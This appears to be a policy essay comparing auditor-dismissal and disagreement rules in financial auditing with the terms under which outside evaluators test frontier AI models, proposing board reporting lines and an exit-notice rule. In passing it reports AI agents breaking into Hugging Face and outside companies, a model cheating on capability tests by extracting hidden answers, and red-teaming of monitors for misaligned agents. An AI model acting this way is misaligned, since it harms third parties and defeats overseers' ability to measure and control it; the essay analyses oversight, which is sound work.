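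Witnesses told the Advisory Committee that the lack of explanation damaged confidence in financial reporting. Some thought that having to give a reason would make audit committees choose auditors more carefully and so increase competition among accounting firms. Grant Thornton, a firm smaller than the Big Four, was the only accounting firm that had publicly asked the SEC for such a rule, according to Compliance Week. It stood to gain from more competition, though its chief executive, Edward Nusbaum, argued that wider disclosure would benefit investors.

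Two other firms objected, but neither argued that auditors would become less candid. Ernst & Young predicted "boilerplate disclosure that is of little benefit to investors" and thought the SEC might do better to lengthen the list of objective events that companies must report. BDO Seidman pointed out that an auditor cannot know why management dismissed it and so cannot confirm or deny a subjective reason. Both objections are strong. A company that wanted a more compliant auditor could say it wanted lower fees, which would often be partly true.

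Even so, requiring companies to give a reason would have some value. A company that now says nothing would have to choose between the truth and a false statement to the SEC, and investigators could later compare its answer with emails and committee minutes. Asking whether the committee agreed would also give its members a reason to find out who had proposed the change. Ernst & Young's alternative would work better for facts that are easy to check, such as whether the auditor, when dismissed, was still waiting for documents it had requested.

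The Advisory Committee also wanted accounting firms to tell the PCAOB whenever they replaced an audit partner before the normal rotation date, and to give the reason unless the partner had retired. Ernst & Young, BDO Seidman and PricewaterhouseCoopers objected, mostly because partners move for many ordinary reasons. The proposal would have covered some partner changes that Item 304 misses, though not the case of Carl Bass, who advised Enron's auditors but did not lead the audit.

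The members approved the final report by 14 votes to 1. The dissenter, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, objected mainly to a different recommendation, according to Accounting Today's *Treasury Audit Committee Releases Final Report*. The SEC has not adopted the requirement to state a reason.

Burks and Stevens doubt that changing Form 8-K again would help, since the SEC has rewritten it several times without making companies more open. They suggest that SEC staff ask about auditor dismissals in the comment letters they already send to companies about their filings, which become public along with the replies. In 2010 the staff asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. Blue Wave replied that the firm had misled it about its expertise, that the partner was "vague and unhelpful", and that its main contact was "an associate still in school". This was far more detail than a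 normal Form 8-K contains, but it was only one side's account, so the SEC would need to ask the former auditor the same questions.

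## Whom AI evaluators report to and what they may publish

Developers of advanced AI systems, like public companies, report on themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, test their new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend. They publish the results in documents called system cards and risk reports. Outsiders have much the same reason to doubt these documents as shareholders do to doubt unaudited accounts, so some developers allow outside organisations, called AI evaluators, to test their models or review their safety practices.

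An external auditor knows before it starts work that it will report to the audit committee and that investors will see its opinion. An AI evaluator usually has to negotiate with the developer over whom it reports to and who sees its findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers that share non-public information typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, which would benefit from more auditing, but they probably also know these contracts first-hand.

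### Who engages the evaluators and who pays

The developer normally decides whether an evaluation takes place. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. On that description, the evaluator starts from the developer's claims, much as an auditor starts from management's accounts. But unlike an auditor, who must cover all the accounts, an AI evaluator may see only what the developer has agreed to share.

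Payment is less of a problem for some evaluators than for auditors. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no compensation for assessing risks, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

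A developer therefore cannot threaten METR's fee, as Enron could threaten Andersen's, but it can refuse access next time. METR marks three of its published evaluations "no company involvement". All three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR needed nobody's permission to publish those findings, but it could not have learned from a downloaded model how the company had trained the model or what the company's staff had seen it do.

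Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a publicly funded part of the government, but its access to unreleased models depends on developers' cooperation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to AISI and its American counterpart. It also said it reported evaluators' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant.

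Commercial evaluators come closer to the auditor's old problem of depending financially on the company under review. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work and Anthropic pays for it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

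A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The signatories compete with firms like Accenture for access, but the same concern was behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's limits on auditors' consulting work. Anthropic itself lists financial and operational independence among its conditions for evaluators. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on the evaluation fee, but its joint business with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with that condition.

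### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and, unusually, explained the terms of the arrangement. METR (2026) had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR said that it had not changed any conclusion or softened its tone because of the review, and that it was free to publish anything based only on public information.

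However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". METR still supported the evaluation as a way to try out methods without the friction of a formal relationship.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. The results were hard to interpret because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

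| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | About 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's uncertainty had no automatic effect like that of an auditor's disclaimer, which would have held up a company's annual report.

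METR had a similar arrangement for its pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, with little supervision.) METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

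METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers give less weight to a report if redactions affected its conclusions, although they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents working on a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

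Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They could not question the model mainly involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI covered their token use, which they valued at about $400,000. According to METR's summary, reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

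The limits on scope probably matter more than the redactions. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But that statement cannot cover evidence they never had a chance to collect. An auditor would have to report such restrictions to the audit committee, while the investigators could report them only to the public, which they did.

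### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. The negotiations that followed were largely about publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

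Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

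METR is so far the only evaluator at the top of Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

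The right to criticise redactions improves on the GPT-5.6 Sol terms. If Anthropic cut a passage because it was embarrassing, METR could say the cut was unjustified, and readers would know something was wrong even if they did not know what. Such a statement resembles the auditor's exit letter, but METR can make it while the engagement continues.

The exclusion of model architecture is harder to assess. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, where they truly matter. The METR team also works under binding agreements and separately from its colleagues, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means fewer people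 at METR can check the team's reasoning against the evidence.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Banks do not choose their examiners, who work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could have refused to let it in. METR has promised that its report will describe its scope, access and limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

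### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded evaluations on 16 November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits on the work or its publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
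| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

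Apollo has the clearest published rules. It will issue two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

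A separate rule covers information learned in conversation. If, for example, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken and OpenAI should have a chance to correct a false claim. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but unwelcome statement out of the report, although readers can see that it refused. Auditors also ask management to confirm in writing what it has told them, but they generally cannot give a clean opinion if management refuses, whereas Apollo can only report that OpenAI refused.

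Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report.

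They have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms support much of their complaint. The evaluators will work for short periods, cannot use the company's internal messaging system, and can talk only to certain people. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also thinks the chosen evaluators are credible and the projects worthwhile, and hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards fuller access.

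The dismissals could matter to evaluators even if OpenAI's account of them is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator that relies on conversations with staff will learn less if the staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

### When an evaluator reaches a different conclusion

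No one outside an AI developer is responsible for settling its disputes with evaluators, so an evaluator's main recourse is to publish. It can publish only if its contract allows, and doing so could cause it to lose future access.

AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with these safeguards, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious attempt to get round them. But AISI could not run the tests needed to verify this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe.

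AISI did not contradict OpenAI, and the safeguards may have worked. AISI was more like an auditor that asks for documents and runs out of time, except that an auditor could refuse to sign until it had seen them. AISI could only record that it had not completed the check, and OpenAI could release the model anyway.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show disagreement in a different way. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research was acceptably low, and METR reviewed that argument. When Anthropic prepared changes to the report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinion.

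Outsiders can therefore compare the reviewer's first view with its later one, which investors in an audited company normally cannot do. They cannot tell from the comparison how much of Anthropic's revision was due to METR. METR also did not judge whether all the missing evidence should stay secret. The report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave these out.

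Evaluators publish some findings that developers would rather not read. In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents. METR had published a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Both companies agreed to the testing, so they were not looking only for praise. But weaknesses a company can repair are less awkward to admit than a judgement that it should not have released a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, so the published cases cannot show how common that is.

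### The developers' boards

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee resembles an audit committee in some respects. In September 2024 the company made it an independent committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models.

Anthropic set up a different kind of body in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their strongest power is electing some of its directors, and they do not hire evaluators.

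None of the terms described above gives an evaluator a right to meet either body or to send it an unredacted report. An evaluator's findings could still reach directors through management or the published report, but a director who relies on executives' summaries may never know how serious the findings were. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators share their full reports with boards. Enron's directors learned little of Andersen's doubts even though they could meet the auditors alone.

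A board committee also needs independence and information to be useful. Unlike an audit committee, OpenAI's committee can hold back the product itself. It would use that power with more confidence if it heard about disputed tests from the people who ran them.

### What pledges and laws require

Amodei and Altman pledged access but left most of the terms for later negotiation. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, according to Tom's Guide. The pledges' force is mainly reputational. Within days, observers were comparing OpenAI's November terms with what Altman had promised.

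Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information, which can make their results less rigorous, and that there is no common way to describe different kinds of access. A developer that offers two days with a finished model and one that opens its training records can therefore both claim to have given appropriate access, and readers may have trouble telling the two apart.

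The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress, would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that without such verification, the public learns only what companies choose to disclose. It cites the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's discovery, months after the event, that its models had broken into three outside companies.

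Their argument is stronger for Anthropic, whose breaches went unnoticed at the time, than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had spotted suspicious activity. Licensing could make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill, since the developer would need a licensed organisation to assess it. But the developer could still look for the most agreeable one, just as companies can shop for opinions among licensed accountants.

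The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, comes closest to the American audit model. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a committee of the board. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord.

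The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its wording on external auditors and evaluators does not specify whether they report to the board committee or to management, or what should happen if they disagree with the company. If OpenAI ended Apollo's engagement halfway through, it might have to explain itself to reporters and the White House, but the accord could not compel it to file anything like a Form 8-K or to publish Apollo's account of what happened.

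## Whether the audit rules could work for AI evaluators

Researchers and officials have proposed borrowing from financial auditing to make outside checks on AI more reliable. They have written much more about who should examine AI developers, and how closely, than about what should happen when an examiner and a developer disagree or stop working together.

### What the existing proposals cover

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want outside auditors to check a developer's safety claims and its practices as a whole. They define four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and largely trusts what the company tells it. At the second, it spends months, sees extensive internal documents and interviews staff. At the third, it spends several years with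 full access to every model. At the fourth, it checks continuously, which is meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors.

By their rough estimate, an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year above that. They recommend the lowest level for advanced AI generally and the second for the leading developers, because the upper two are not yet feasible. The level matters in a dispute because an auditor that has taken a company's word for something has no evidence to contradict it. They also want a non-profit body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw their accreditation.

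A developer could do some of the checking itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that examines the developer's controls and works from a plan the board approves. They favour a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. Employees can handle secret material more safely, but outsiders may suspect them of judging their own company too leniently. Such a team could also help a developer meet the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to decide who assesses their risk controls and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

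Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, question whether financial auditing is the right model for every kind of check. They compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear plant cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the market. Private firms do most financial auditing, where the potential harm is lower and the information less sensitive. For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review a developer's governance and security. If they are right, the audit rules suit those reviews better than tests of whether a model can help with biological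 weapons.

*Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, draws ideas from public comments. One is an oversight board like the PCAOB. Another is to have public companies assess their internal controls over AI each year and an auditor attest to the assessment. The accounting firm PwC urged policymakers to treat financial reporting as the "gold standard", though accounting firms might expect to sell the new audits.

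| Proposal | Reporting line | Dismissal | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Full report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators | No rule in the sections on independence and disputes | The company may answer draft conclusions, and arbitration can settle what remains |
| Gomez and colleagues | Internal audit reports directly to the board | Not discussed in the main text | Not discussed in the main text |
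| Stein and colleagues | Public bodies run or oversee the audits | Leaves out transparency and enforcement after an audit | Leaves out transparency and enforcement after an audit |
| NTIA | None | None | None, though an oversight board would judge conflicts of interest |

Only Brundage and colleagues offer a remedy for disagreements, which is arbitration. An audit committee, by contrast, can press management to change the accounts but can't tell the auditor what to conclude. Arbitration seems suitable for disputes over access or redactions, which need to be settled quickly, but less suitable for disputes over the conclusion, because an evaluator that had to publish an arbitrator's view would no longer be giving its own.

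### A reporting line to the board

Nobody has yet tested the full set of audit rules on AI developers. Any judgement about how they would work there, including those that follow, is inferred from the evidence on auditors and from evaluators' current terms.

The auditor's reporting line depends on independent directors who have authority over the auditor's appointment and pay, and on the threat of delisting if a company takes that authority away. The AI industry has some independent directors, such as those on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but the published terms give evaluators no right to meet them.

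No listing rule fills this gap. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many leading developers were still private, so Rule 10A-3 usually doesn't apply to them. Even at a listed developer, the rule covers the financial auditor, not the people who test the models.

A developer could create most of this reporting line on its own by changing its committee's charter and the evaluator's contract. The evaluator would send its full report to the committee and management at the same time, and would meet the committee without executives before each release decision. The committee would have money for further tests and would have to approve any decision to end or narrow the evaluator's work.

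The approval requirement is probably the most valuable of these. Executives kept considerable influence over the choice of auditor even after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and an AI developer's safety staff would likely influence the choice of evaluator too, since they know which evaluators are competent. The best evidence for the value of independent directors comes from cases where an auditor has given an unwelcome opinion and management might want to punish the auditor. A committee could therefore leave the choice of evaluator largely to safety staff but control dismissal, where the audit research suggests its authority matters most.

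A charter is easy to change, however. Without a threat like delisting, the same board could cancel the arrangement after the first unwelcome report. A large customer could provide part of that threat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI services for uses such as health and defence, and a government could add the reporting line to its conditions. This would not influence a developer with little to sell. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise outside customers.

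### A duty to report disagreements

When the appliance maker and its auditor differed by $8 million over the warranty reserve, both accepted the same accounting rules and knew that $5 million was material. Brundage and colleagues, however, find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI. A developer and an evaluator could therefore reach results as far apart as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol without either of them breaking a rule.

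A developer's published safety policy could serve as the missing standard. Many of these policies commit the developer to extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. An evaluator can disagree with the developer about whether a model has reached that level, even if nobody agrees on how dangerous the level is.

This approach is weak when a company promises little, because its evaluator then has few claims to dispute. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers often make vague claims about their safeguards and set the level of unacceptable risk very high in their policies. They recommend that evaluators register their questions, measures and criteria before testing, mainly to prevent bias. Registration could also make disputes easier to recognise if the developer wrote down in advance which result would contradict its claim.

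No law or auditing standard defines a disagreement over a capability test. A workable definition, adapted from Item 304, might be a difference of opinion between the evaluator's lead and the person responsible for the developer's safety assessment about the test method, the meaning of the result, the access needed or the public description of the work. The difference would count if the evaluator would have changed its conclusion or added a reservation had the developer not resolved the matter to the evaluator's satisfaction. It would still count after the two sides settled it, unless new facts had removed the difference.

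Suppose a developer called Calderwick has promised to restrict access to any model that can complete at least 20 of a fixed set of 40 expert-level hacking tasks. Its staff give a new model one attempt at each task, and it completes 16. An evaluator called Northmoor allows five attempts and better tools, and the model completes 22. As in auditing, the board should hear about more disputes than the public does.

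| What Northmoor found, against Calderwick's 16 | Report to the board? | Disclose if Northmoor leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 tasks, and Calderwick then restricts access | Yes | Yes, although they settled it |
| 19 tasks | Yes, as a sign that Calderwick's method understates the model | No, since both results are below 20 |
| 22 tasks, until Northmoor discovers that six successes came from leaked answers | No | No, since new facts removed the difference |
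| Somewhere between 17 and 24 tasks | Yes | Yes, if Northmoor would not have agreed that the model was below 20 |
| No result, because Calderwick changed the model during the test | Yes, as a difficulty | Yes, as a reportable event |

The fourth row has no close equivalent in the warranty dispute. An accountant who accepts a range of estimates accepts any figure inside it, but an evaluator whose range of test results includes the threshold can't vouch for the developer's claim. The definition of a disagreement therefore has to cover cases where the evaluator is uncertain and the developer wants to publish a confident answer.

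The auditor's duty to report difficulties would be easier to apply to AI evaluators than the duty to report disagreements, because it needs no agreed measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues list obstacles that evaluators face. Developers allow too few queries, update a model during the test so that earlier results no longer hold, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their systems are busy. Testing time is rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. A director with no technical training can understand such difficulties, for example that the company changed the model on the ninth day of a ten-day test.

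Auditors also have reason to carry out their duties because a PCAOB inspector may read their working papers. AI evaluators have no such inspector. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their proposed overseer could, among other methods, have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. This could expose a suppressed dispute better than reading files does. If a second evaluator got 22 where the published result was 16, the overseer would have a reason to ask what the first evaluator had found. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model, and the second evaluator would need to know exactly how the first one had run the tests.

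### Escalation to a regulator

Section 10A works, to the extent it does, because an auditor can point to a broken law, the SEC can investigate, and the client cannot sue the auditor over its report. Most of these conditions are missing in AI. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in existing regulation, which generally required developers only to have safety policies of some kind. An evaluator that finds a model alarmingly good at hacking has therefore usually not found an illegal act.

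The European duty on auditors is a better starting point than the American one because it also covers serious threats that don't involve breaking the law. An AI evaluator's duty to report could begin when it concludes that a developer is using or releasing a model without the safeguards that the developer's own policy requires. The evaluator would first tell the board committee, as an American auditor must first tell the board. If the committee did not act by a short deadline, the evaluator would tell the regulator. The duty should cover use inside the company as well as public release, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

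The regulator would need the skills to judge such a report. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, a large share of them technical specialists if public bodies do the testing themselves. An agency that ran its own tests could check an evaluator's claim instead of relying on the two sides' accounts. The regulator would probably receive few reports at first, since the SEC received few in the early years of Section 10A.

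Protection from lawsuits may matter more to AI evaluators than to accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators have far less capital than developers and may turn down work on the riskiest systems. An evaluator might fear that a developer would sue if honest findings caused the developer's share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators that follow good practice, but warn against leaving nobody liable for harm. Section 10A offers a suitably narrow model, since it protects only the auditor's report to the SEC.

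Part of this could start without new legislation. A developer's confidentiality agreement could allow the evaluator to inform a named agency, and the developer could promise not to retaliate. But a contract cannot give the agency power to act on what the evaluator reports.

### Disclosure when an evaluator leaves

A public company must have an auditor every year, so investors expect to hear who replaces one that leaves. An AI developer can stop inviting an evaluator, and outsiders may not notice. Evaluations do not follow a yearly cycle either. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly evaluation would happen only once every three releases or so. Many evaluations are done under separate short contracts, so a developer that dislikes a result can let the contract end without dismissing anybody.

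An exit rule for AI would therefore need triggers that Item 304 lacks:

- Early ending: either side ends the work before the evaluator has finished what they agreed.
- Withdrawn access: the developer removes or suspends access that it promised, for whatever reason.
- Reduced scope: the developer takes a risk, a model, a type of access or working time out of the plan, or offers the next evaluation on narrower terms.
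- Non-renewal: the developer releases a more capable model without inviting the evaluator that tested the previous one for the same risk.

Outsiders can detect these events only if they know what the two sides originally agreed. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes do not name their evaluators. A short notice at the start, giving the evaluator's name, the subject, the access and the planned end date, would let outsiders compare what was agreed with what happened. The notice could also supply information for the public register that the paper proposes, which would show each developer's lead auditor and its recent conclusions.

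The timing of auditors' dismissals was more informative than companies' explanations, so a developer should also state how long before a planned release its evaluator left.

### A model notice

In this invented case, Calderwick's new model, Calderwick 5, is due for release on Friday 19 March 2027. On Monday 1 March the company cuts off Northmoor's access. If the rule copied the deadline for Form 8-K, Calderwick would have to publish a notice by Friday 5 March, which might read:

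1. Event. On 1 March 2027 Calderwick ended Northmoor's access to Calderwick 5, 18 days before the planned release. The agreement allowed access until 12 March.
2. Reason. Calderwick was concerned about the security of Northmoor's connection to its systems.
3. Unfinished work. Northmoor had completed its hacking tests. It had not completed its tests of whether the model deliberately performs badly when it recognises a test.
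4. Board. The board's safety committee approved the decision on 2 March, after it had taken effect. The committee met Northmoor without executives on 3 March.
5. Disagreements in the past 24 months. In October 2026 Calderwick and Northmoor disagreed about whether Calderwick 4 was capable enough at hacking to require restricted access under Calderwick's policy. Calderwick accepted Northmoor's conclusion and restricted access.
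6. Reportable events. On 24 February Northmoor advised Calderwick that it needed certain training records to finish its work. Calderwick had not supplied them when it ended access.
7. Replacement. Calderwick engaged Pellan Testing on 4 March. On 17 February it had asked Pellan whether one attempt at each hacking task was an adequate test, and Pellan advised that it was. Northmoor may answer all of Pellan's questions.
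8. Effect on results. Calderwick will publish the results for Calderwick 5 under both Northmoor's method and Pellan's.
9. Northmoor's response. Calderwick has given Northmoor this notice and asked for a letter stating whether it agrees. Calderwick will publish the letter within two business days of receiving it. Northmoor may also state whether it considers anything omitted here to be necessary for an accurate account.

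Most of the notice follows Item 304. Paragraph 5 covers a dispute the two sides had settled, and paragraph 7 covers opinion shopping. Paragraph 8 adapts the rule that a company must sometimes show what its accounts would have looked like under the former auditor's method. Such a comparison should be easier for a test than for an accounting estimate, because Calderwick can run the model both ways.

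The requirement to state a reason comes from the US Treasury advisory committee's 2008 proposal, and it has the weakness that accounting firms predicted. Calderwick's security concern may be real or an excuse, and Northmoor cannot know which. But the notice gives the dates along with the reason, so a reader can see that Calderwick consulted Pellan about the disputed method 12 days before it ended Northmoor's access, and that Northmoor was still waiting for records.

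A private developer that broke such a promise would not face SEC enforcement. The contract could instead include a fallback like the one in Section 10A. If Calderwick published nothing by the end of 5 March, Northmoor could itself publish the event, the date and the unfinished work.

### Objections and replies

A public notice might reveal something dangerous. Brundage and colleagues note that in sensitive fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information that evaluators should not publish widely. A statement that a model has just crossed a threshold for biological weapons could also attract people who want to make them. Trade secrets raise a similar concern. The model notice avoids most of these problems by naming the subject of a dispute but not the method or the score, much as Item 304 does not require amounts. The full details would go to the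 board committee. In a few cases the notice itself would have to wait until the developer had fixed a weakness, and an arbitrator or the proposed overseer could decide how long. A developer should not make that decision alone, because it could claim that almost any embarrassing fact about its model is a secret.

The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations probably employed only a few hundred full-time people on advanced AI. An evaluator might decline the next engagement because it has no staff to spare, and readers could mistake that for a protest. The notice can prevent this mistake by identifying who ended the work, and the evaluator can confirm it in its letter. The shortage also makes financial independence difficult. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees may raise doubts about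 the firm's independence, and an evaluator with few possible clients could easily exceed that. But the shortage makes exit disclosure more useful in one way, because a developer that drops its evaluator may be going without one altogether.

Critics of wider audit disclosure worry that it would make both sides less frank, and the same could happen with AI evaluators. An engineer might say nothing to an evaluator if the remark could end up in a public notice. The audit research has not measured this effect. The rule can reduce the risk by covering only disputes between the people in charge, which would exclude an engineer's casual doubts. Secrecy does not guarantee frankness either, because some employees need protection from their managers more than they need privacy. Before the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, some Boeing employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator.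 Internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite found that 39 percent of them perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

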